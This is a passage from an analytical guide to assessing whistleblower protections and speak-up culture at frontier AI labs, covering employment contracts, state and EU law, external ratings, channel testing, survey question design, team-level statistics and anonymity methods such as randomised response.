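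A policy should never require staff to report internally before they go to a regulator. AIWI cites two figures about the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and people who first reported internally made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. The figures describe different populations, so they only suggest that internal reporters are more likely to suffer retaliation than people who go straight to the SEC. If the populations were the same, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer it (95/75 divided by 5/25). Part of the gap probably arises because an employer can't punish someone for a report it never learns about.

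The last thing to check is how the company defines retaliation. OpenAI's definition covers dismissal and demotion, as well as reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, which leave few records. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who sincerely thinks less of a critic's work, as participants did in Burris's experiments, could therefore give that person a lower rating without violating the policy. The definition also can't settle a dispute over motive, such as the one over OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in October 2026.

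### Reading the contracts

An employment contract can remove protections that a company's policy promises. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly grant them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Most US technology workers are also employed "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason.

An assessor should ask for blank templates of the employment, confidentiality, equity and severance agreements, and then for a sample of signed ones, since individually negotiated terms don't appear in templates. These are the terms to look for:

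- a confidentiality clause with no exception for regulators, or one that makes staff notify the company first;
- a ban on criticising the company, especially if it also forbids mentioning the ban;
- a right to cancel vested shares, buy them back or block their sale;
- an arbitration clause that keeps disputes out of open court;
- a clause that gives the contract priority over company policies.

OpenAI's exit agreements show why checking the policy alone isn't enough. In the announcement published with its current policy, OpenAI (2026) says it opened the Integrity Line for anonymous concerns in April 2024. A month later it faced a public row over the non-disparagement agreements that departing staff had to sign to keep their vested equity. An assessor who looked only at the hotline would have concluded that OpenAI welcomed criticism, and would have missed that under the exit agreements criticism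 could cost a former employee a large part of their pay.

Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the equity condition, The Information reported. A second dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied it had ever tried to prevent such disclosures, and published its policy that October.

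Exit terms can also bind people for years. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. After she published a memoir, an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting it or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which recounts the case, gives Meta 10 out of 10 for listing the forms of retaliation it forbids and 0 for exempting safety disclosures from confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements.

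Asking companies about their contracts is a poor substitute for reading them. In late 2025, OpenAI responded to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports to regulators. It also said it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements with individuals. Templates may not show those clauses, which is a good reason to ask for signed agreements as well.

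### The legal minimum in December 2026

The law sets a floor under company promises, but the height of that floor depends on where someone works and what they report.

California's SB 53 is the main US statute written for frontier AI. It protects covered employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the investigation of their reports. AIWI lists two further duties: quarterly reports to officers and directors, and an annual notice to staff of their rights. It notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit to either of these or to the monthly updates. OpenAI may do all this in practice, so an assessor should ask for the annual notices and quarterly reports.

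SB 53 has two large gaps. It defines "covered employees" as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks, which could exclude a product engineer who comes across a danger by chance. Its catastrophic threshold also excludes many serious harms. Illinois has matching duties in its own law, SB 315.

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, regulates frontier developers, but the Index lists state whistleblower provisions only from California and Illinois. Staff in New York would probably rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, Section 740 of the Labor Law. It protects employees who reasonably believe their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it covers reports to a supervisor. It may be more useful to our engineer than SB 53 because it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic.

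The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Under the AI Act's original timetable, this extension took effect on 2 August 2026. The protection covers former staff, job applicants, contractors and people who help a whistleblower. It also covers public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In November 2025, the EU launched an online tool for reporting AI Act concerns securely. But someone with a safety concern still has to connect it to a breach of EU law, which is easier where the AI Act requires developers to manage that risk.

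No federal statute fills the gaps in the US. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Older federal laws help in some cases, particularly fraud against investors, but they have limits that are easy to miss. For example, the US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who report only inside their company and not to the SEC.

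### How outside raters score the companies

The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whistleblowing in three parts: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and what the company's record shows. For the second part, its staff rate 29 items, sorted into five groups, from 0 to 10, drawing on international standards and the EU directive.

| July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
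|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral each score 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai score 0.

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group averages, so an item counts for more in a small group. Moving one item from 0 to 10 adds 0.25 points to the total in the eight-item channels group and 0.5 in the four-item AI group. OpenAI gets 0 for anonymous two-way reporting even though its policy promises it. Full marks on that item would raise its score from 5.4 to 5.6. Google has 10 on all four AI-specific items but a group average of 9. Correcting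 that average to 10 would lift Google to 5.8 and into first place.

The scores also rest on unequal evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that anyone can check, while Google's score comes from its own survey answers about internal documents. The Institute concedes it can't verify company claims. It also gives 0 where it has no information, so a zero may mean a company lacks a safeguard or hasn't disclosed one. The near-zero scores for oversight show that almost no lab has told the public how it checks its own system, though some labs may still check theirs.

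The third part, on reporting culture and track record, comes closer to measuring whether staff can speak without penalty. The Institute's benchmark for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months. A lab of 1,000 people could therefore meet the survey benchmark even if 300 of them did not agree. The evidence on each company consists mostly of press reports and court cases, and the Institute found no public record of incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Like a low complaint count, an empty record is weak evidence of a healthy culture. A panel of experts then grades each company on governance as a whole, and the experts judge for themselves how much weight to give whistleblowing relative to matters such as corporate structure.

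Safety framework ratings use narrower evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and a reason for each score. Totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice and that they score the presence of a commitment, not its quality.

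These limitations are especially serious for "speak-up culture", on which xAI reportedly scored 75% in a rating of this kind, based on its framework's text. The score measures how closely that text matches a rater's criterion, not the share of staff who feel safe or the share of concerns that reach a manager. The Future of Life Institute, which looked for the details of a working policy, gave xAI 1.0 out of 10.

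xAI's own answers show how much a general commitment can leave open. In July 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that investigations into whistleblower reports needed management approval, that its policy didn't provide for anonymous reporting, and that it protected only current employees. By late 2025 its answers on approval and anonymity had apparently reversed. Either xAI rewrote its policy within months or one set of answers was wrong, and an outsider can't tell which because the policy isn't public.

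A high framework score has some value. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise about whistleblowing may therefore be easier to enforce if the company puts it in the framework and not only in an internal policy. xAI's 75% could mean that it has made a promise someone might hold it to, but the score doesn't measure whether xAI has kept that promise.

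### Publishing the policy, then the results

AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign, launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, asks companies to publish two levels of information. Level 1 is the full policy, including how investigations work and staff rights. Level 2 is evidence of how the system performs, such as the number and outcome of reports, retaliation complaints, and whether staff know about and trust the system. The campaign's main page, *AI Companies*, calls merely stating that a policy exists "Level 0".

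OpenAI reached Level 1 in October 2024. Anthropic followed in December 2025, though with a policy limited to its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed only fragments of their policies, and the Index found no public policy from Mistral. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent the campaign a cease-and-desist letter.

No major AI lab has reached Level 2. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and to internal and external reviews, but not to publishing the results. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% released whistleblowing statistics. Labs could do the same without exposing trade secrets, though a small lab might have to combine several years of cases to avoid identifying people.

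Level 2 data would be far more useful to an assessor than another well-drafted policy, because a good record takes longer to build than a good policy, which a company can write in a week. Outsiders would still need a way to check the figures, because the company would be choosing and counting its own cases.

### Testing a channel in use

An assessor with the company's cooperation can find out whether a channel works by sending test reports through it. A sensible procedure has five steps:

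1. Get written permission from a board member or committee, and don't warn the team that runs the channel. Under a policy like OpenAI's, a knowingly false report has no protection, so a tester without permission could face discipline.
2. Write realistic reports that accuse no real person, for example about a fault that the company has already fixed.
3. Vary one feature at a time. Send some reports by name and others anonymously, and include both rule-breaking and lawful but dangerous conduct. Make at least one about a decision by a senior leader.
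4. Record the time to an acknowledgement and to a reply that deals with the substance, whether investigators can question an anonymous sender, and everyone who learns of the report.
5. Reveal the test as soon as these measurements are complete, so that investigators don't waste time on it.

The company's own deadlines are the obvious standard for response times. Where it has none, the Index uses seven days for an acknowledgement and three months for feedback. Automatic acknowledgements shouldn't count as replies. If the company answers misconduct reports in two days and safety reports in three weeks, a combined average would hide how long an engineer worried about a dangerous launch has to wait.

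A few test reports can reveal a broken channel but can't prove that a channel is reliable. A company that ignores 26% of reports would still have about a 5% chance of answering ten test reports in a row (0.74¹⁰), so even if all ten are answered, failure rates up to about 26% remain plausible. Twenty answered reports out of twenty would lower that limit to about 14%. The tests also can't measure penalties, because the tester has no career at the company to lose. The company's real cases can provide closure times, but those times need to be checked separately.

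Staff can't use a reporting channel if they can't find it. AIWI interviewed current and former lab insiders and found that many didn't know or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. According to at least one former insider, managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. Looking up the procedures could therefore mark someone as a potential critic, so an assessor should find out who can see the records of training and of visits to the policy page.

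To measure knowledge, the assessor can pick staff at random and ask them to show how they would report the engineer's concern, including what they would do if their own manager had approved the launch. Because selection is random, taking part reveals nothing about a person's views. Asking people to show the route is better than asking whether they know it, because many will say yes and then open a dead link or name someone who has left. If 60 of 100 people find a working route, the true share across a large lab is probably between 50% and 70%. At Lab A, where 200 people had a concern, a 60% share would mean that about 80 of them couldn't find the channel even if they trusted it.

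## Writing the survey questions

Withheld concerns leave no record, so an assessor has to ask staff how many of them have kept one to themselves. Psychologists have published questionnaires on most parts of the problem, and it makes sense to borrow from these before writing new questions. But none of the standard ones measures how often staff withhold concerns, so a lab that uses one unchanged could get a reassuring score even if most of its worried staff say nothing.

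### What the published scales measure

The best-known scale is the seven-item team survey in Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), which studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Respondents rate how well statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" describe their team. Some statements are negative ("If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you"), so the researcher reverses their scores before averaging. Only one item is directly about raising problems. On a five-point version, a team that gives that item the worst score and the other six the best would still average 4.4.

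*Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice* (Liang, Farh and Farh, 2012) has five survey items on suggesting improvements and five on warning of problems. The warning items fit safety concerns better. One describes pointing out problems "even if that would hamper relationships with other colleagues". The study, of Chinese employees, also found that psychological safety was more strongly linked to later warnings than to later suggestions, which supports measuring the two separately. But the scale measures voice, meaning how much people speak up, and this is a poor guide to how much they withhold. Researchers often have supervisors fill in voice scales about their staff, and supervisors don't know about the concerns that staff never raised with them.

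Two other scales cover the reasons for silence. In *Do I Hear the Whistle…?* (2013), Knoll and van Dick measure four motives with three items each: futility ("because nothing will change, anyway"), fear ("because of fear of negative consequences"), protecting other people, and keeping an advantage for oneself. Knoll and colleagues later tested the scale on 8,222 employees in 33 countries, which is useful for labs that recruit worldwide. Brinsfield's *Employee Silence Motives* (2013) covers six motives in about 30 items. Its most useful addition for an AI lab is diffidence, which means being too unsure of oneself or one's point to speak. This would cover staff who think they need solid data first.

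| Scale | What it measures | Items | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmondson | Whether a team feels safe for taking interpersonal risks | 7 | 0.82 |
| Liang, Farh and Farh | How much someone suggests and warns | 5 + 5 | Above 0.8 |
| Knoll and van Dick | Four motives for silence | 12 | About 0.8 or higher |
| Brinsfield | Six motives for silence | About 30 | About 0.8 or higher |

Alpha shows how closely people's answers to the items in a scale move together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them:

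alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Seven items with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 2.8 / 3.4, or 0.82. A three-item scale needs an average correlation of about 0.6 to match that, so writers of short scales tend to use items that are close to rewordings of each other. A high alpha therefore doesn't prove that a scale measures the right thing, because seven versions of a bad question would also have a high alpha.

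### Choosing what people report on

Most published scales measure attitudes. Everyone can answer an attitude question, including people who had no concern this year, so these questions work even in small groups. Measuring the silence rate depends on staff recalling what they did about a concern, and few may have had one. Suppose 20 of 100 randomly chosen staff had a concern and 10 of those 20 kept it quiet. The silence rate is 50%, but with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. People also forget small worries and misdate large ones. Asking about a fixed period, such as the past 12 months, limits these errors better than asking whether something "ever" happened.

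Asking about colleagues lets people describe fear without admitting their own, but the survey can then record one event many times. If ten teammates know that an engineer dropped an objection, all ten may report a colleague who stayed silent, and the assessor can't tell whether that was one incident or ten. Assessors should use questions about colleagues to measure climate, and ask respondents about their own behaviour when they need to count incidents.

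A hypothetical scenario gives everyone the same concern, so an assessor can compare labs whose real problems differ. But people overrate their own courage. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange had an experimenter ask 149 students to help recruit friends for a plainly unethical study. About 77% complied and 9% reported the experimenter to an ethics committee. Of a separate group of 138 students who only read a description of the situation, 65% predicted that they would report it. An assessor shouldn't treat answers to a scenario as a forecast of behaviour, though a difference between two teams' answers may still be meaningful.

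Each question should also make clear whether it is about the team or the company. Edmondson's items are about "this team", so they can miss fear of senior leaders. Detert and Treviño found that both direct managers and the leaders above them influence whether employees speak up, so a lab survey needs at least one question about direct managers and one about executives.

### Why a general question can't give a silence rate

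To calculate a silence rate, an assessor has to ask five questions in this order: "Did you have a concern?", "Did you raise it?", "With whom?", "What happened?", and "If you didn't raise it, why not?" The first question gives the number of people who had a concern, which a complaint log doesn't show. The next two show how many of them told nobody who could act on it.

Companies more often ask whether staff agree with a statement such as "I feel able to raise safety concerns here". Most of the people who answer may have had no concerns to raise, and their answers can outweigh those of everyone who did. For example, if everyone answered the survey at the two labs of 1,000 people that each logged 40 reports, each lab would have 1,000 answers but only 40 reports.

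| Staff who agree they feel able to raise concerns | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Among those with no concern | 720 of 800 | 741 of 950 |
| Among those who raised a concern | 30 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Among those who withheld a concern | 30 of 160 | 5 of 10 |
| All staff | 780 (78%) | 780 (78%) |
| Silence rate | 80% | 20% |

Both labs would pass the Future of Life Institute's benchmark of 70% agreement, even though four in five people with a concern at Lab A kept it to themselves. The agreement question measures what people expect, but it can't replace a count of how many people with concerns kept quiet.

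Two separate percentages can't show how many employees saw a problem and stayed silent out of fear. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers research by Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. The research found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased outputs, and that three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. In a workforce of 1,000, that is 280 witnesses and 300 people who feel unsafe reporting. The two groups might not overlap at all, or every witness might feel unsafe. Even then, some witnesses may have reported what they saw despite their fear.

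### The 82% figure

An October 2026 survey by the Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, appears to supply the missing figure for how many AI workers keep quiet about their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. The article's headline shortened the first finding to "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety".

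The question combines three kinds of concern, only one of which is safety. An employee who thought a sales demonstration overstated a product's accuracy but said nothing would count toward the 82%. Such cases may be common, since nearly a quarter of respondents believed their company overstated its AI's capabilities. The total doesn't separate safety from the other concerns, so the share who stayed quiet about safety could be anywhere from 0 to 82%.

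The wording also limits silence to one place and one motive, so it counts some people who weren't silent in any way that matters to an assessor and misses some who were.

| What the person did | Correct answer to Movchan's question | Withheld a safety concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Let a doubtful sales claim pass because objecting felt risky | Yes | No |
| Felt it was risky to raise a safety concern in the meeting, and told the manager an hour later | Yes | No |
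| Withheld a safety concern because nobody would act on it | No | Yes |
| Raised every safety concern | No | No |
| Had no concern | No | No |

The remaining 18% includes all of the last three rows, so it isn't a silence rate. The motive built into the question also biases the follow-up about reasons. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. These respondents had already agreed that speaking felt risky, so the figures can't show whether fear is a more common reason for silence than the belief that speaking up is futile.

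The 82%, like the 85% in Milliken and colleagues' interviews, is a share of people, not of concerns. If each respondent had ten concerns over the years and a 16% chance of withholding each one, about 83% would have stayed quiet at least once and 49% more than once, which is close to what Movchan reported.

Without knowing how many people answered, how Movchan found them and what made someone an "AI worker", readers can't apply the 82% figure to frontier labs or to anyone else beyond the respondents. "AI worker" could cover a safety researcher at Anthropic, a developer who adds a chatbot to a shopping site, or a marketer at an AI start-up. By contrast, AIWI names the six labs whose employees may take its survey. If Movchan had drawn 200 people at random from a clearly defined group, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 5 points. If it recruited through its clients or social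 media, the margin of error would not account for the resulting bias.

The agency's record is a reason to ask for the questionnaire and the data. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports that the news site Futurism found the agency, Movchan, had used more than a dozen invented publicists to pitch stories to journalists. Founder Nadya Movchan said the agency had bought ready-made mailboxes, which came with names and pictures, as a temporary measure a few months earlier. Journalists then found such pitches dating from 2025. PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) adds that one publicist's portrait carried the watermark of a face-generating website. The founder conceded that the work fell below her standards and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

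The survey is weak evidence that some people who work with AI recall keeping quiet in a meeting. Movchan, as a PR agency, benefits when journalists repeat a striking number, and it had recently misled journalists about who was writing to them, though none of this shows that it invented the survey answers. The survey doesn't estimate how often staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind keep quiet, and an assessor shouldn't use it as a baseline for another lab.

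### What the Gladstone interviews offer instead

For a report to the US State Department published in March 2024, the company Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The report included excerpts from what lab employees had said in private, without naming them or their employers.

The excerpts are more specific than Movchan's percentages. Perrigo recounts that one person described a lax approach to safety at a lab that didn't want to slow down, and that another thought their lab couldn't contain the kind of system it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately judged their labs' security too weak to stop a capable attacker from stealing models. A person with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety evaluations.

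The interviews can't provide a rate, because the 200 experts weren't all lab employees and people with worries had more reason to talk. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues were content. The interviews are also dated, because they took place before OpenAI dropped the equity condition from its exit agreements and before California passed SB 53.

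Gladstone's interviews are useful for choosing a questionnaire's answer options. They include concerns about security and rigged evaluations, which a list covering only model behaviour would miss. The survey should also ask separately about telling a colleague with authority and telling an outsider, since an employee who confided only in Gladstone has not raised the concern inside the lab.

### A questionnaire for an AI lab

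The following draft has 12 questions. It should open with a definition, because staff who think that a concern needs solid evidence may otherwise answer that they had none:

*A safety concern is a worry that a model, test, safeguard or decision at this company could contribute to serious harm. Please include worries you were unsure about and worries that involved no broken rule.*

1. In the past 12 months, did you have a safety concern about this company's work? (Yes / No)
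2. Think of the most serious one. What was it mainly about? (How a model behaves / The quality or honesty of testing / Safeguards / Security / A launch decision / Something else)
3. Did you tell anyone at the company who could act on it? (Yes, in full / Yes, but I softened it or left out something important / No)
4. Whom did you tell? Tick all that apply. (My manager / A more senior leader / A safety, security or legal team / A hotline / A board member / Colleagues who couldn't act on it / Someone outside the company / Nobody)
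5. If you raised it, what happened to the concern? (The company changed something / Someone looked into it and explained why nothing would change / Someone acknowledged it and I heard no more / I got no response / It's too early to tell)
6. If you raised it, did any of these happen to you in the following months? Tick all that apply. (Lower rating or bonus / Loss of a project, computing power or access / Exclusion from meetings / Open criticism / Thanks or recognition / None of these)
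7. If you told nobody who could act, or softened the concern, why? Tick all that apply and mark the main reason. (It could hurt my job, pay or immigration status / People would see me as difficult / Nothing would change / I wasn't sure enough / I didn't know where to take it / I thought an agreement forbade it / It could get someone else into trouble / Someone had already raised it / Something else)
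8. In the past 12 months, have you seen or heard of anyone here losing out because they raised a safety concern? (Saw it / Heard of it / Neither)
9. People in my team can tell our manager about a serious safety concern without harming their own position. (Five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree")
10. People in my team can tell an executive about a serious safety concern without harming their own position. (Same options)
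11. If someone in my team raised a serious safety concern, a person with the power to act would look into it. (Same options)
12. Two weeks before a launch, someone in your team gets a test result suggesting that a safeguard sometimes fails. They can't yet explain it, and an executive has already approved the launch. How likely are they to tell that executive? (Five options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely")

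Questions 2 to 7 are only for people who had a concern. Respondents who notice that "yes" leads to six more questions may start to answer "no". One remedy is to give everyone else matching questions about their most important technical disagreement of the year. This makes both paths the same length and also shows whether staff who argue freely about experiments keep quiet about safety.

Question 6 lists thanks and recognition as well as losses, because a list of only losses would hint at the expected answer. Answers to it can't show that raising a concern caused a loss, which would require comparing staff who raised concerns with similar colleagues who stayed quiet. The reasons in question 7 draw on Knoll and van Dick and on Brinsfield, with added reasons related to contracts and immigration. Questions 9 to 11 separate fear of speaking up from the belief that it would change nothing, as Britain's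 NHS staff survey also does.

An assessor should fix the scoring rules before seeing any answers, because the silence rate depends on which reasonable rule is used. For example, if 100 respondents had a concern, and 45 raised it in full, 15 softened it, and 40 told nobody who could act on it, the silence rate is 40% if softened concerns count as raised and 55% if they count as silence.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Silence rate |
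|---|---|---|
| Told nobody who could act | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Also count people who softened the concern | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Leave out 10 who stayed quiet because someone had already raised it | 30 / 90 | 33% |

The 40% figure follows the definition most directly and should be the headline, with the other two reported beside it. All three cover only each person's most serious concern, so they will understate the silence rate across all concerns if people are more willing to raise serious concerns than minor ones.

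Before launching the survey, the assessor should ask eight or ten employees to answer it aloud and explain how they understood each question. If someone says "I assumed you meant catastrophic risk", the question has a fault that reliability statistics would not reveal. After that, the wording should stay the same from year to year, because even a small change can shift the answers and make it look as if the company has changed.

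### When individual answers describe a team

Questions 1 to 7 are about events individual staff members have experienced, and the assessor should count those events. Questions 9 to 12 are about climate, and averaging a team's answers makes sense only if its members broadly agree.

The usual check is an index of within-group agreement called r_wg. It compares the variance of a team's answers with the variance that would result if people picked options at random:

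r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

With five equally likely options, random answers have a variance of 2. Consider how two teams of five might answer question 10.

| | Answers | Average | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team X | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Team Y | 1, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 3.0 | −0.5, usually reported as 0 |

Researchers commonly accept agreement of 0.7 or more as enough to treat a team's average as its shared climate. Team X meets that threshold, but Team Y has the same average without a shared view. The person in Team Y who answered 1 may have misread the scale, or may be the only member who ever challenged an executive. An assessor who dismisses Team Y's result as noise could therefore miss the most important answer in the survey.

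The cutoff is also less strict than it looks. People tend to choose favourable options in workplace surveys even when they have no firm opinion. If those answers were split 5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 25% across the five options, from least to most favourable, their variance would be 1.34, and Team X's r_wg would drop from 0.75 to 0.63.

High agreement inside teams doesn't show that teams differ. If everyone in the company answered 4, every team would have perfect agreement and there would be no team climates to compare. The intraclass correlation, ICC(1), measures how much of the variation in answers comes from which team people belong to. It uses the variation between teams (MSB) and within teams (MSW), both of which statistical software reports, and the number of answers per team, *k*:

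ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) ÷ (MSB + (*k* − 1) × MSW)

With ten answers per team, an MSB of 3 and an MSW of 1, ICC(1) is 2/12, or 0.17. About a sixth of the variation is therefore between teams, which is plenty for a workplace survey. ICC(2), which measures how reliable each team's average is, equals (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67, just under the customary threshold of 0.7. With the same ICC(1), it would rise to 0.80 for teams with 20 answers and fall to 0.50 for teams with five. Small specialist teams therefore have the least reliable averages, and at an AI lab these may be the teams that work most closely with the risks.

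A company-wide average is worse because it gives those teams almost no weight. For example, 800 of a lab's 1,000 staff might agree with question 10, including 24 of the 30 people in its safety team. If the lab then dismisses a prominent safety researcher and only 6 of the 30 still agree, agreement in the safety team falls from 80% to 20%, but the company-wide figure falls only from 80% to 78.2%. A board that sees only the company-wide figure would probably attribute the change to chance.

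A lab-wide average can hide fear among the staff who may have the most to report. Harris told TIME that the lab employees who followed the risks most closely were often the most worried. Suppose that a safety team makes up 3% of a lab's staff, and that 20 of its members had a concern and 16 withheld it, while 80 people in the rest of the company had one and 24 withheld it. The lab's overall silence rate is 40%, but the rate is 80% in the safety team and 30% elsewhere. The safety team accounts for 40% of the withheld concerns. An assessor should therefore report results for safety, security and evaluation staff separately from everyone else's, combining teams that are too small to protect their members' anonymity.

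## Getting honest answers from people who fear exposure

A well-worded question still gives a misleading result if frightened staff avoid the survey or answer it falsely. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 500 employees, or 40%, withheld a safety concern in the past year. If 45% of those people reply to a survey, compared with 70% of everyone else, the assessor gets 90 replies from people who withheld a concern and 210 from people who didn't. The result is 30%. If a third of the 90 then deny it, the result falls to 20%, half the true share. (These are shares of all staff, not silence rates.)

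Staff with the most to lose have the strongest reasons to skip the survey or lie. An engineer whose visa depends on the lab gains almost nothing by admitting that they withheld a concern, and a leak could seriously harm them.

People seem to find it much easier to report what happened to others than what happened to them. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (slides by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024) gives figures from a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers in Bangladesh. About 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and 0.1%. Part of the gap exists because several people can witness the same incident, but we would also expect a gap if victims hid what had happened to them.

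### Anonymous and confidential surveys

In a confidential survey, the operator knows who gave each answer, or could work it out, and promises not to tell the employer. In an anonymous survey, nobody, including the operator, can connect an answer to a person. If reminders go only to people who haven't replied, the operator is tracking individuals, and staff have good reason to doubt a promise of anonymity.

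In a confidential survey, the operator can make sure each employee answers once, see which teams aren't replying, and take details such as team and length of service from company records. But this creates a file linking names to answers, which someone could leak or a court could order the operator to hand over. Deleting the file soon after the survey closes limits how long that risk lasts.

Human resources staff are a poor choice to run the survey, because they also handle ratings and dismissals. An outside firm is better, but the company is still its client, so the contract should bar the company from seeing individual answers. Employees should be able to read that clause before they reply.

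An employer that manages its staff's laptops may be able to see who opened a survey, however carefully the survey's operator handles the data. AIWI therefore tells lab employees to take its survey on a personal device and a private network.

### Group sizes and subtraction

Most operators publish results only for groups with a minimum number of replies, often between five and ten. This stops a manager from reading a three-person team's results directly, but the manager may still be able to work them out by subtracting one published group's results from another's.

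| Group | Replies | Withheld a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Safety division | 31 | 13 |
| Safety division, staff with over a year at the lab | 30 | 12 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Both published groups are far above a minimum size of ten, but anyone who knows that the division has one new recruit can now tell how that person answered. Publishing percentages instead of counts doesn't help, because readers can work out that 42% of 31 people is 13 and 40% of 30 is 12. Withholding a small team's result also fails if the lab publishes its overall result and those of every other team.

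An assessor can prevent most of this by choosing the breakdowns before the survey opens and applying the minimum to the difference between any two overlapping groups. Rounding results to the nearest five percentage points and leaving out the exact number of replies give further protection. Results near 0% or 100% need separate treatment, because if all ten members of a team say they withheld a concern, publishing that result exposes all of them.

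Answers to background questions can identify people even if nobody publishes a breakdown. With 20 teams, four bands for length of service and a yes-or-no question about visa sponsorship, there are 160 possible combinations, which in a lab of 500 is an average of about three people each. An assessor should ask only for details that the analysis will use.

Written comments are the hardest answers to keep anonymous. A comment may describe a meeting that only five people attended, and an AI lab could use one of its own models to compare the comment's writing style with years of internal messages. The operator should give the company only summaries of the comments.

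A drawback of these rules is that they hide the results of small specialist teams. They also protect only the published results and don't stop someone who obtains the individual answers from reading them, so some survey methods add randomness to the answers themselves.

### Randomised response

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to the statistician Stanley Warner, who proposed randomised response in 1965. In one common version, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "In the past 12 months, did you keep a safety concern from everyone at the company who could act on it?"

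- On a 1, they answer "yes", whatever the truth.
- On a 6, they answer "no", whatever the truth.
- On a 2, 3, 4 or 5, they answer truthfully.

A "yes" no longer proves anything about one person, but the assessor can still estimate the total. Among 300 respondents, the die should make about 50 people say "yes" and 50 say "no", leaving 200 truthful answers. If 110 people say "yes", about 60 of those answers are truthful, and 60 of 200 is 30%. In general, if *p* is the true share:

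share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × *p*

*p* = (share answering "yes" − 1/6) ÷ (4/6)

With 110 "yes" answers, the share is 36.7%, and (36.7 − 16.7) ÷ 0.667 gives 30%.

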